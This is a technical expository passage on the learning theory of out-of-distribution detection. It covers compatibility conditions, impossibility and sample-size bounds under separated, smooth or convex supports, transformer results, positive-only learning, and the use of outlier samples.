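In their 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues proposed a general test for learnability called the compatibility condition. For each ordinary distribution P in the domain space and each tolerance, the class must contain a single detector that works for every Q paired with that P, meaning that its false alarm rate and miss rate are each within the tolerance of the lowest in the class. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient when inputs are bounded and the domain space contains only finitely many ordinary distributions. They conjectured that it is also necessary and sufficient in general, provided the class is learnable in ordinary supervised classification.

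The gapped intervals are a counterexample. With the class of all detectors that accept every point from 0 to 1 except one, no learner succeeds from ordinary samples alone, even though supervised learning is possible and the compatibility condition holds. Any single point in the interval can be accepted or rejected, but no detector rejects two, so the class has VC dimension 1 and supervised learning is possible. The compatibility condition holds because each gapped P is paired with only one outlier, the center of its gap, and the class contains a detector that rejects that point.

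In Garov and Chaudhuri's own version, the outlier can be anywhere in the gap, and they state the compatibility condition separately for each pair. If the gap is centered on the outlier, the example also refutes the original wording.

If there are only finitely many possible ordinary distributions, a learner with a large enough sample can identify the right one and output the matching detector. But there are infinitely many gapped distributions, and for any sample size, some have gaps too narrow for the learner to see in the sample. So a good detector can exist for every P without a learner being able to find it.

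### Accepting only what cannot be an outlier

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general procedure for using a domain space. Given a sample, the procedure lists every pair (P, Q) whose P could have produced it, meaning that all the examples lie in the support of P. It then accepts an input only if the input lies outside the support of Q for every pair on the list. The true pair is always on the list, so the procedure never accepts an outlier.

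The earlier cut-off learner is a special case of this procedure. It handles pairs in which Q lies to the right of P, where the numbers that might be outliers are exactly those above the largest example. For the gapped intervals, every unseen number between 0 and 1 might be the outlier, so the procedure accepts none of them and its false alarm rate is 1.

We can turn the procedure into a learner with the stopping rule from the whole-number example, testing the detector on fresh ordinary examples until false alarms are rare enough. This gives at least non-uniform learning whenever the false alarm rate for each pair approaches zero as the sample grows.

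The extra assumptions that Garov and Chaudhuri study have different effects. A known bound on the diameter of P's support, the greatest distance between two of its points, sometimes turns non-uniform learning into uniform learning:

| Assumption added to disjoint supports | No bound on the diameter of P's support | Known bound on the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than τ apart | Non-uniform | Uniform |
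| P or Q has a Hölder-continuous density | Non-uniform | Uniform |
| P has convex support, one dimension | Uniform | Uniform |
| P has convex support, two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| P has convex support and a density, two or more dimensions | Non-uniform | Non-uniform |

An entry of "impossible" or "non-uniform" in the table means that at least one domain space meeting the assumption allows nothing better, though others may be easier. The bound does not help when disjointness is the only assumption, because the gapped intervals already lie between 0 and 1.

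### Supports separated by a known distance

Suppose the supports of P and Q are more than τ apart and the learner is given τ. If it accepts exactly the inputs that lie within τ of at least one ordinary example, its miss rate is zero, because no outlier can be that close to an ordinary example. It makes a false alarm only when a new ordinary input is farther than τ from all of its examples.

For example, let P be any distribution on the unit square and let τ = 0.25. A 6 × 6 grid divides the square into equal cells, each with a diagonal of about 0.236. This is less than τ, so one example in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell. A false alarm can therefore happen only if a new ordinary input falls in a cell that contains no examples.

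If a cell has probability p under P, the probability that a new input falls in it and all N examples miss it is p(1 − p)^N. This is at most pe^(−pN), which has its maximum at p = 1/N, where it equals 1/(eN). Adding up the 36 cells gives

expected false alarm rate ≤ 36/(eN).

This is below 0.05 once N reaches 265, whatever the shape of P within the square.

A guarantee in the PAC form, which must hold with a stated confidence, takes more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof ignores cells with probability below ε/M, where M is the number of cells, because together they hold at most ε. The sample misses any given one of the heavier cells with probability at most e^(−εN/M). It is therefore enough to have

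N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

For the square with ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,740 examples.

The number of cells depends only on τ, the dimension and the size of the region that P can occupy. A known bound on the diameter of P's support limits that size, so one sample size works for every pair, which makes learning uniform. Fang and colleagues had noted that separated supports allow learning, for instance with a nearest-neighbor detector, when the whole input space is closed and bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri require only P's support to be bounded, so the outliers may lie anywhere.

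Without a bound on the diameter, the learner can first estimate how large a region it needs to cover. It takes one example as a center, draws 148 more, and measures the distance to the farthest. With probability at least 0.975, a ball with that radius contains at least 97.5% of P. The learner then divides up the ball and proceeds as before. The second stage needs more examples when the ball is larger, so learning is non-uniform.

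The learner has to know the separation τ in advance, because samples from P contain no information about the distance to Q. If it assumes τ = 0.25 but the true separation is 0.1, it may accept outliers, and a test on ordinary examples will not reveal the mistake.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri adapt supervised learning's No Free Lunch theorem to show that uniform learning fails without the bound. They define a VC dimension for the domain space. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every split of the set into two groups, some pair (P, Q) in the space has the first group in the support of P and the second in the support of Q. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

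The theorem concerns domain spaces defined only by the supports, so changing how probability is distributed within each support gives another member of the space. If such a space has infinite VC dimension, uniform learning is impossible.

For the proof, suppose the learner has N examples. Choose 3N points that the domain space shatters and pick 2N of them at random. Let P spread its probability evenly over those 2N points, and let Q spread its probability evenly over the other N. (If the supports contain further points, these get a negligible share.) The learner sees at most N of the ordinary points, and the sample doesn't help it distinguish the remaining ordinary points from the outliers. If it accepts all the unseen points, it misses every outlier, at a cost of π. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the ordinary probability, at a cost of at least (1 − π)/2. Mixing the two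 does no better, because the unseen points are interchangeable. For at least one choice of the 2N points, the average risk is therefore at least

min{π, (1 − π)/2}.

This applies directly to separated supports. On an unbounded line, a row of points spaced 2τ apart can be arbitrarily long, and each point may belong to either P or Q. For any fixed sample size, some row is long enough that the learner fails.

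In a bounded region, only a limited number of points can be more than τ apart, so uniform learning is possible. But the number can be enormous in high dimensions. Take the unit cube in n dimensions with τ = 0.25. A grid with four points along each side has a spacing of 1/3, so the domain space shatters all 4^n grid points. The theorem then gives a number of examples that is too small for any learner, while the cell argument gives a number that is always enough:

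| Dimensions | Cells needed | Examples that are enough for an expected false alarm rate below 5% | Examples that leave every learner with a worst-case risk of at least 0.2 when π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6² = 36 | 265 | 5 |
| 3 | 7³ = 343 | 2,524 | 21 |
| 5 | 9⁵ = 59,049 | about 434,000 | 341 |
| 10 | 13¹⁰ ≈ 138 billion | about 1 trillion | 349,525 |

In ten dimensions, the separated case is uniformly learnable, but guaranteeing success takes a sample far too large to collect. Even with 349,525 examples, every learner's worst-case risk is at least as high as that of accepting every input.

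Part of the growth comes from keeping τ at 0.25 while the cube's diagonal gets longer. If τ grew in proportion to the diagonal, six cells along each side would still be enough. But ten dimensions would still need 6¹⁰ cells, or about 60 million, and the corresponding sample would be about 445 million examples.

These figures are for the worst possible P. If P occupies only 1,000 of the cells, the expected false alarm rate is at most 1,000/(eN), and about 7,400 examples bring it below 5% in any number of dimensions. The learner doesn't need to know in advance how many cells P occupies, since it can measure its false alarm rate on fresh examples and stop once the rate is low enough.

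Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that ordinary inputs and outliers may be well separated in the internal representation of a suitably trained neural network, where many practical detectors measure distances. They acknowledge that their results still fall short of explaining why such detectors work on so many benchmarks. One explanation they propose is that the theory assumes an adversary who picks the worst pair for each learner, and benchmarks have no such adversary.

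Unlike in supervised learning, a finite VC dimension does not make detection learnable. Even non-uniform learning fails on the domain space of gapped intervals, which has VC dimension 1. The dimension is 1 because each Q produces only one number, so no Q can produce both points of a two-point set.

It is also not enough for the supports of P and the supports of Q to form simple families. In another of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, inputs are positive whole numbers and Q always produces the same number m. For some n ≥ m, P gives probability 1/n to each number from 1 to n except m and spreads the remaining 1/n over all numbers above n. The possible supports of P have VC dimension 1, and so do those of Q. Uniform learning is still impossible because n may be much larger than the sample, leaving m as one of many unseen numbers. Non-uniform learning is possible by the method from the earlier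 whole-number example.

They do prove a positive result for ordinary supports of VC dimension 1, under two further conditions. The domain space must contain one ordinary distribution whose support no outlier distribution overlaps, and the learner must be able to query which combinations of two points the domain space allows. The possible supports can then be arranged in a tree, and the learner moves along a branch as far as its examples reach. It needs (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, the same number as the earlier cut-off learner, which moves along a line instead of a branch.

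### Smooth densities

Supports can be disjoint and still come arbitrarily close to each other, in which case no fixed τ works. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how quickly a density can change may replace the separation. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for all x and y.

When γ = 1, the condition means that the density's slope is never steeper than C. The learner must know both constants, but only one of the two distributions has to satisfy the condition.

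Suppose Q has such a density, q. Since the supports are disjoint, q must be zero everywhere on the support of P. It can't rise quickly from zero, so few outliers can be close to an ordinary example. In one dimension, with C = 2 and γ = 1, a gap of width g in the ordinary inputs can hold at most g²/2 of Q's probability, so a gap of width 0.01 can hold at most 0.00005. The earlier impossibility proof put all of Q into an arbitrarily narrow gap, which this condition rules out.

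If P lies between 0 and 1, a detector can divide this interval into 40 cells of length 0.025 and accept each cell that contains an example. Every point in an accepted cell is within 0.025 of a point where q is zero, so under these constants q is at most 0.05 throughout the cell. The accepted cells have a total length of at most 1, so the miss rate is at most 0.05. By the same calculation as for the square, 295 examples bring the expected false alarm rate below 5%.

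If P has the smooth density instead, ordinary inputs become rare near the outliers. With the same constants and cells, a cell that touches the support of Q has a probability under P of at most 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125. A learner that knew the probability of every cell could reject all cells at or below that level. It would accept no outliers and reject at most 40 × 0.00125 = 0.05 of the ordinary inputs. A real learner must estimate these probabilities by counting examples, so it uses smaller cells and leaves a margin for error. A single example in a cell is not enough to accept that cell, as it was when Q was smooth.

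In both cases, a known bound on the diameter of P's support fixes the number of cells and makes learning uniform. Without that bound, the learner again starts by finding a ball that contains most of P, and learning is non-uniform. Uniform learning fails because the line contains any number of separate intervals of length 3, each long enough to hold an entire density with slope at most 1. Each interval may belong to P or to Q, so the No Free Lunch argument works with intervals in place of points.

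Many textbook distributions are smooth, but smoothness doesn't guarantee disjoint supports. A bell curve is smooth, but its support is the whole line, so no Q on the line can have a disjoint support. A uniform distribution's support can be disjoint from Q's, but its density jumps at each end, so the result applies only if Q is smooth.

### Convex supports

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the support of P is convex and disjoint from that of Q, no outlier can lie between two ordinary examples. The learner can therefore accept the convex hull of its sample, the smallest convex set containing it, without accepting an outlier.

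In one dimension, the hull runs from the smallest example to the largest. The false alarm rate exceeds ε only if the sample misses the lowest or the highest ε/2 of P's probability mass. With (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, this happens with probability at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 148 examples. The number doesn't depend on the length of the interval, so learning is uniform even without a bound on the diameter.

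In the plane, convexity is not enough. Suppose P spreads 99% of its probability evenly along the edge of a disk and puts the other 1% inside. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that meets the edge only at sampled points, so it leaves out practically all of the 99%, however large the sample.

Other learners do no better in the worst case. Cut a thin slice off the disk along a straight line, restrict P to what remains, and let Q always produce one point on the arc that was cut off. What remains is still convex, and if the slice is thin enough, a sample will almost never reveal that it is missing. The same argument as for the interval, with slices in place of gaps, gives a worst-case risk of at least π(1 − π). Bounding the diameter doesn't change this result, because the whole construction fits within one disk.

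The example relies on P putting probability on an edge, which has no area. If P has a density, the edge has probability zero, and accepting the hull works for every such P. The proof uses a point's Tukey depth, which is the smallest probability that P gives to any half-plane containing the point. The hull contains a point exactly when every half-plane containing that point also contains a sample point. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so a large enough sample has a point in every half-plane whose probability is above a chosen level. The hull then contains every point whose depth is above that level. Every point inside the support has positive depth, so the hull's probability under P approaches 1 as the sample grows.

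The required sample size depends on how much of P lies at shallow depth, and no single size is enough for all convex supports, so learning is non-uniform. For any N, take a regular polygon with 3N corners and draw a tiny disk around each one. Let P put nearly all of its probability on any 2N of the disks and spread the rest over the space between them, so that its support is convex. If the disks are small enough, this support does not touch the other N disks, so Q can lie on those. With N examples, the learner again cannot tell the unseen ordinary disks from the outlier disks. The polygon can be scaled down to fit inside a circle of any size, so bounding the diameter does not make learning uniform either.

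## How rich must the class of detectors be?

In supervised learning, a hypothesis class that is too small limits accuracy but doesn't prevent learning. If no detector in the class is perfect, the learner can still use labeled examples to find the best one. When a learner has only ordinary samples, a class that is too small can make learning impossible, because the best detector then depends on the outlier distribution and the share of outliers, neither of which the learner observes.

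The class of single intervals on the line has VC dimension 2. Suppose P produces the numbers 1 and 3 equally often and Q always produces 2. The supports are disjoint, but any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. An interval that contains all three numbers has a false alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1. One that contains only the number 1 has a false alarm rate of 1/2 and a miss rate of 0. The lowest risk in the class is therefore min(π, (1 − π)/2), which bends at π = 1/3, so the linear condition fails, as it did for overlapping distributions.

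Detectors made of two intervals solve this problem, but they fail when P produces 1, 3 and 5 and Q produces 2 and 4. However many intervals we allow, some P and Q with disjoint supports need one more.

### Why a finite VC dimension is not enough

Fang and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension has this weakness if each input is rejected by at least one detector in the class and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept. No learner restricted to such a class succeeds on all pairs with disjoint supports.

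A counting argument shows why. Let the class have VC dimension d, and take d + 2 points that one of its detectors accepts. By Sauer's lemma, there are at least d + 3 ways to split these points into accepted and rejected that no detector in the class produces. So for some non-empty group B of these points, no detector accepts all of B and rejects all the other points.

Let P be uniform on B, and let Q always produce the same point, chosen from the others. One detector in the class has no false alarms and another has no misses, so a learner that succeeds at every π must bring both error rates close to zero. With enough examples, it must almost always accept all of B and reject the outlier. But it receives only samples from P, so it behaves the same way whichever of the other points is the outlier. It must therefore accept all of B and reject all the other points, which no detector in the class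 does.

### Finite input spaces

When the number of possible inputs is finite, the same reasoning determines exactly which classes are large enough. Suppose all ordinary inputs form one class, and the hypothesis class includes a detector that accepts everything and, for each input, a detector that rejects it. Fang and colleagues show that detection is then learnable on all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the hypothesis class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. With three yes-or-no features, for example, there are 8 possible inputs and 256 possible detectors, so the hypothesis class must contain at least 255 of them.

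With such a class, the learner can accept exactly the inputs it has seen. If there are N possible inputs, its expected false alarm rate after n examples is at most N/(en), by the same calculation as for grid cells. For 8 inputs, 59 examples bring this below 5%.

This guarantee is of little use for images because there are far too many possible images to memorize. Even N/3 examples are too few in the worst case, by the No Free Lunch argument.

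Fang and colleagues extend the positive result to several ordinary classes by combining a detector with a classifier. They require that the loss for confusing two ordinary classes be no greater than the loss for rejecting an ordinary input, which is true when every mistake counts equally.

### Neural networks

A neural network with a fixed architecture has a finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem applies to it whenever the input space is infinite. If the input space is finite, some fully connected architecture is large enough to represent every detector, and Fang and colleagues show that larger versions of it also work. They prove the same for detectors that threshold a network's largest class probability or free-energy score. They present this as theoretical support for such methods, but the support is weak because it requires an architecture large enough to represent every labeling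 of the inputs.

Fang and colleagues' results for a smaller domain space are more informative. Suppose the learner knows a measure μ of the size of regions, such as area, and the whole input space has finite size. Suppose also that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in the support of μ. Outliers then fill all the space that ordinary inputs leave empty and cannot concentrate in a tiny gap. Under these conditions, detection is learnable with a class of finite VC dimension if the class contains a perfect detector for every pair. For neural networks with one ordinary class, they show that containing these perfect detectors is also necessary, provided that some detector in the class attains the lowest risk for each pair.

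Among the detectors that accept every example, a learner can choose the one that accepts the smallest region. If the class has finite VC dimension, this detector's false alarm rate will be low. Its region is no larger than the true ordinary region, so it wrongly accepts no more space than it wrongly rejects. Given the density limits, its miss rate is therefore at most b² times its false alarm rate. If b = 2, a false alarm rate of 1% means a miss rate of at most 4%.

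### Transformers

*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

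Zhou and colleagues assume that P and Q have disjoint supports and use the same condition on the cost of errors as Fang and colleagues. They again conclude that detection is learnable only if the input space is finite, and they give two network sizes that they say are sufficient:

- **Narrow and deep:** Each block has two attention heads and four feed-forward units. The number of blocks is of order τ(1/δ)^(τd), where τ is the number of tokens, d is the number of values per token, and δ is a resolution that depends on the inputs.
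- **Wide and shallow:** There are two blocks, each of width (K + 1) × 2τ(2τd + 1), where K is the number of ordinary classes.

Both sizes are impractical. Even with four tokens of two values each and δ = 0.1, the first formula gives 400 million blocks, not counting a constant factor. The second gives a width of about 8.7 million for ten classes and a 32 by 32 color image cut into 64 tokens of 48 values each.

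The claim for two blocks also cannot hold for every finite input space. The stated width doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the network has a fixed, finite VC dimension v. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that v is finite elsewhere in the same proof. By the counting argument above, learning fails once there are v + 2 possible inputs, so the width must grow with the input space.

They suggest that a transformer of unlimited size might be able to learn even when the input space is infinite. For uniform learning, which is what their definition requires, the No Free Lunch theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri rules this out. The theorem applies to all pairs with disjoint supports on an infinite input space, even if the learner can output any detector.

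For smaller networks, Zhou and colleagues derive a lower bound on what they call the probability of learnability, roughly the share of the data on which detection can be learned. The bound has the form

(1 − x)^((K + 1)^(N + 1)),

where N is the number of possible inputs and x is an approximation error that shrinks as the attention and feed-forward layers grow in suitable proportion. The exponent is so large because there are (K + 1)^N ways to label N inputs as outliers or as members of one of K classes, and the proof asks the network to represent all of them. With one ordinary class and ten possible inputs, the bound exceeds 1/2 only if x is below about 0.00034. With 100 possible inputs, x must be below about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

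Even if a network is large enough to represent a good detector, training may also fail to find it. In experiments on clusters of artificial data, Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained with the usual classification loss accepted outliers as ordinary. Adding a loss term for the choice between accepting and rejecting was not enough without outliers in training, because the term is almost zero once the network classifies the ordinary inputs correctly. Detection improved when they also generated artificial outliers for training, and three clusters of these worked better than one.

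### Learning from positive examples

So far, the domain space has contained all pairs with disjoint supports, whatever the hypothesis class. We can instead let it contain only the pairs for which some detector in the class is perfect, so that a larger class allows a larger set of pairs. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s as learning from positive examples only, where the positive examples are the ordinary inputs, the negative ones are the outliers, and π is unknown.

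The natural learner accepts an input only if every detector in the class that accepts all the examples also accepts that input. The set of inputs it accepts is called the closure of the sample. The perfect detector is in the class and accepts all the examples, so the closure never contains an outlier. This is Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure of accepting only what cannot be an outlier, applied to a domain space defined by a class of detectors.

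For example, suppose the class consists of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes. The closure of the sample is its bounding box, the smallest such rectangle that contains it. A new ordinary input falls outside the box only if it is farther left, right, up or down than all n examples. Among n + 1 independent inputs, at most four can be the farthest in one of these directions, and the new input is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The expected false alarm rate is therefore at most 4/(n + 1), whatever P is. With 79 examples, this bound is 5%.

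With probability at least 1 − δ, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the false alarm rate below ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 351 examples. In ten dimensions, a box has 20 sides, and 399 examples bring the expected false alarm rate to 5%. The earlier guarantee, for supports that are a known distance apart, required about a trillion examples in ten dimensions, so knowing that a box separates P from Q helps the learner much more than knowing the distance between their supports.

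Half-planes give the opposite result. The class of half-planes has VC dimension 3, so supervised learning is easy. But suppose Q always produces the same point on a circle and P is uniform on a million other points on the circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from all the others, so the class contains a perfect detector wherever the outlier is. A learner with a thousand ordinary examples cannot tell the outlier from the ordinary points it hasn't seen. As with the gapped intervals, its worst-case risk is therefore at least about the smaller of π and 1 − π.

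Mihaly Gereb-Graus found the general rule in a 1989 thesis. As Ben-David and colleagues state it in their paper on positive-only learning, a class is learnable from positive examples if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. Axis-aligned rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are also axis-aligned rectangles, or empty. Half-planes don't, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle.

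The rule concerns intersections because the learner must reject every point that could be the outlier. Suppose any of 100 points could be the outlier, and a different detector rejects each one. To reject all 100, the learner has to use the intersection of those detectors. If the outlier were known, the one detector that rejects it would be enough.

Most familiar classes fail this test. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) describe the known learnability results as largely negative, but they show that samples from a suitable reference distribution make every class of finite VC dimension learnable.

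### Learners that must stay within the class

The closure might not belong to the class. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner can output any detector. Requiring the learner to be proper doesn't affect which classes are learnable in supervised learning, but Ben-David and colleagues show that it does when only positive examples are available.

Their example has three possible inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and two detectors. One accepts 0 and 1, and the other accepts 0 and 2. Suppose P always produces 0, while Q always produces 1 or always produces 2. An improper learner can accept only 0 and make no errors. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2, so its average miss rate is at least 1/2 for one of the two possible outliers.

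This example also contradicts a remark by Garov and Chaudhuri that the choice of class doesn't affect learnability as long as the class contains a perfect detector for every pair. Their positive results may not hold for a smaller class, because it can lack the detector their learner outputs.

B. K. Natarajan showed in 1987 that a class has a proper learner that never accepts an outlier if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every sample that one of its detectors accepts in full. Natarajan conjectured that the same condition is necessary for learners that may occasionally accept outliers.

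Ben-David and colleagues refute this conjecture. They show that the class doesn't need to contain the closure if the learner can choose at random among detectors that accept slightly too much. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and each detector accepts 1 and one other number. If the learner has seen only 1s, the closure contains only 1, and no detector in the class accepts only 1. But the learner can pick the second number at random from 2,048 possibilities. Whatever the outlier is, the chosen detector accepts it with probability at most 1/2,048.

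The general condition is called uniform exterior separability. For every η > 0, there must be a single number M that works for every sample that some detector in the class accepts in full. For each such sample, the class must contain M detectors (repeats are allowed) that all accept the whole sample, and at most a fraction η of them may accept any given input outside the closure. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

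The learner picks a detector at random from the list. This detector accepts each outlier with probability at most η, so the expected miss rate is at most η. A finite VC dimension keeps the false alarm rate low for every detector that accepts a large enough sample. The example with three inputs fails the condition because, in any list of its two detectors, at least half accept input 1 or at least half accept input 2.

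Some classes can be learned only if the learner makes random choices. In the whole-number example, a learner without randomness always outputs the same detector after seeing n copies of 1. If that detector accepts 1 and 57, it misses every outlier when Q always produces 57. Such an outlier exists for every n, so no sample size is enough. But the learner needs very little randomness. Choosing among 2,048 detectors takes 11 coin flips, and in general the number of flips grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension plus log(1/(εδ)).

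In the example that Ben-David and colleagues use against Natarajan's conjecture, the learner doesn't need coin flips. One detector accepts only 1, another accepts only 2, and each of the rest accepts 1, 2 and one larger number. Samples with many 1s, many 2s and nothing else are difficult because their closure is not in the class. For these samples, the learner can accept 1, 2 and the number of 1s in the sample. This count varies enough from sample to sample that no particular outlier is likely to match it. If P produces 1 and 2 equally often, the most likely count has a probability of about 8% with 100 examples and 0.8% with 10,000.

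When 1s are very rare in the sample, this learner outputs the detector that accepts only 2, even though that detector rejects some of the examples. A deterministic learner has to do something like this. Suppose a sample of n numbers contains a single 1 and otherwise only 2s. A deterministic learner that accepts every example must also accept some third number, and it picks the same one every time. If Q always produces that number and P produces 1 with probability 1/n, then with probability above 1/4 the learner accepts everything Q produces. In realizable supervised learning, by contrast, any rule that fits all the examples works if the VC dimension is finite.

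A proper learner may also need a sample size that depends on the target. Suppose each detector accepts 1, 2 and every whole number from some starting point onward. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, an improper learner can accept just those two numbers. A proper learner must pick a starting point, and however it picks, even at random, some number is so large that the learner almost certainly accepts it. That number could be the outlier, with the true starting point beyond it. So no single sample size is enough for all targets. The learner can still succeed for any given target by raising its starting point as the sample grows, since it eventually passes the true one.

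### The cost of a larger class

A larger class can reject outliers that a smaller class would have to accept, but it needs more ordinary examples to keep false alarms rare. We can see both effects by generalizing the bounding box to polygons whose sides face k evenly spaced directions in the plane. When k = 4, these are rectangles. The learner accepts the smallest such polygon that contains its n ordinary examples. A new ordinary input falls outside only if it is farther than every example in at least one of the k directions, so the expected false alarm rate is at most k/(n + 1).

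Now suppose P is uniform on a disk. Even with unlimited data, the polygon includes some space outside the disk, near its corners, and the learner misses every outlier there:

| Directions (k) | Examples that guarantee an expected false alarm rate of at most 5% | Extra area accepted with unlimited data, relative to the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 | 27% |
| 8 | 159 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 319 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 639 | 0.3% |

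The VC dimension of this class is k, so it has to grow for the learner to catch outliers closer to the disk. If we allow every direction, the learner accepts the convex hull of its sample, and the extra area disappears. But then no fixed number of examples is enough for every P, because P may put most of its mass on the edge of the disk, as in the earlier example.

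## When do samples from some outlier distributions make detection learnable?

With ordinary samples alone, a learner succeeds only if it starts with enough information about the outliers it may face. Outlier samples can supply some of that information. If the learner has samples from every outlier distribution that may appear in the test, and one detector in its class works for all of them, it doesn't need information about which will appear. If the test outliers may come from a distribution it has never sampled, samples from other outlier distributions may not help at all.

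### One detector for every possible outlier distribution

A learner that sees only samples from P must choose a detector without knowing which Q is paired with P. The compatibility condition of Fang and colleagues guarantees that the class contains a single detector that works for every Q that can be paired with P.

The linear condition is weaker because it concerns one pair at a time. Suppose P is uniform on 4 to 6, and the outliers come either from Q₁, uniform on 0 to 2, or from Q₂, uniform on 8 to 10. The class contains all rules of the forms "accept numbers up to t" and "accept numbers from t". The rule "accept numbers from 3" is perfect against Q₁, and "accept numbers up to 7" is perfect against Q₂, so the linear condition holds for each pair. But any rule in the class that accepts some of P also accepts all of Q₁ or all of Q₂, so each rule's false alarm rate and two miss rates add up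 to at least 1. The same is true of a learner's average rates, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, however many ordinary examples the learner has. Adding intervals to the class would solve the problem.

If there are finitely many ordinary distributions and inputs come from a bounded region, compatibility is enough for learning, even with infinitely many outlier distributions. For each possible P, the learner of Fang and colleagues stores a sample from P and a detector that suits every Q paired with P. It compares the new examples with each stored sample, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, and outputs the detector stored with the closest sample.

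The excess risk of this learner after n examples is at most a constant times n^(−(1−θ)/2), where θ can be any number between 0 and 1. For small θ, this bound shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√n, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. The constant depends on how much the ordinary distributions differ. For example, suppose P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, either with or without a gap of width w. If there is no gap, the learner cannot know this until an example falls where the gap would be. With probability 0.95, this happens within 299 examples for w = 0.01, and within about three billion for w equal to one billionth.

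A simpler learner works without a bounded region. Any two different distributions assign different probabilities to some region, so for each pair of candidates, the learner can count how many examples fall in such a region. With finitely many candidates, its chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially as n grows.

Fang and colleagues justify the finite setting by noting that researchers have only a finite number of ordinary datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This justification is weak because the learner in the theorem must know in advance which distributions are possible and which detector suits each, and nobody has that knowledge for CIFAR-10. The theorem also covers only risk, and Fang and colleagues found no counterpart for AUC.

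They also state that compatibility is necessary in this setting, but their proof works only if each P has finitely many possible outlier distributions. A successful learner has low error against each Q separately, averaged over training samples. The proof uses a single training sample for which the error is low against every Q at once. Such a sample exists when there are finitely many outlier distributions, because the sum of the learner's average errors can be made arbitrarily small, but it may not exist when there are infinitely many.

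A counterexample needs only one ordinary distribution. Let P be uniform on 0 to 1, and let Q_j always produce the number 1 + 1/j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Detector j accepts only the numbers from 0 to 1 and the number 1 + 1/j. It misses every outlier from Q_j, so no detector works against all the outlier distributions, and compatibility fails. Yet a learner with n examples can pick j at random from 1 to n and use detector j. It never raises a false alarm, and its average miss rate is at most 1/n against every outlier distribution. The learner can pick j without extra randomness by multiplying its first example by n and rounding up.

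Ben-David and colleagues used the same device for learning from positive examples. The condition becomes necessary again if it allows a random choice among detectors, with the error against each Q low on average over that choice, because any successful learner's output is such a random choice.

### A known list of outlier distributions

Now suppose P can be any distribution, but the learner knows a list of k outlier distributions. The test outliers come from one distribution on the list, and its support is disjoint from P's.

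The learner draws n ordinary examples and discards every listed distribution whose support contains one of them, since that distribution cannot be the true Q. It then rejects every input in the support of a remaining distribution and accepts everything else. The true Q always remains, so the miss rate is zero.

To bound the false alarm rate, take any group of listed distributions and consider the region that their supports cover together. If this region has probability above ε under P, then all n examples miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are 2^k possible groups. The probability that the examples miss even one region of this kind is therefore at most 2^k e^(−εn). Since the learner only ever rejects a region that all its examples have missed, its false alarm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

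n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For k = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 199 examples, regardless of the shape of P or the number of dimensions.

This learner follows the general procedure of Garov and Chaudhuri, which accepts only points that cannot be outliers. No learner succeeded on the gapped intervals, but a learner given a list of the ten possible outlier points succeeds by rejecting all ten, without seeing any examples. It raises no false alarms because P gives those points zero probability.

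The number of examples must grow in proportion to k in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 rare inputs, one of which is the outlier. P produces a single common input 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 999 rare inputs. A learner that cannot tell the outlier from the rare inputs it hasn't seen must reject nearly all of those unseen inputs to keep its miss rate low. Its expected false alarm rate then stays above 5% until it has seen about half of the rare inputs, which takes about 6,900 examples. The formula gives 13,923 for k = 1,000, about twice as many.

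The same learner also handles test outliers drawn from a mixture of several listed distributions. If the supports of these distributions are all disjoint from that of P, the learner discards none of the distributions and rejects the outliers from each. An infinite set of outlier distributions can therefore be as easy to handle as a finite one if its members are mixtures of a few known sources.

The method is fragile, though. If the ordinary examples include even one outlier, the learner may discard the true Q and then miss every outlier it produces. If the listed distributions are bell curves, each one's support is the whole line, so the first ordinary example eliminates them all.

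### One sample from each source

Practitioners rarely know the exact support of an outlier distribution, but they may be able to sample it. For example, a dermatology department could collect photographs of ten other skin diseases. Suppose the learner has n examples from P and n from each of k outlier sources, and that the test outliers come from one of these sources or a mixture of them. The learner can estimate each detector's false alarm rate and its k miss rates, then choose the detector whose largest estimated error is smallest.

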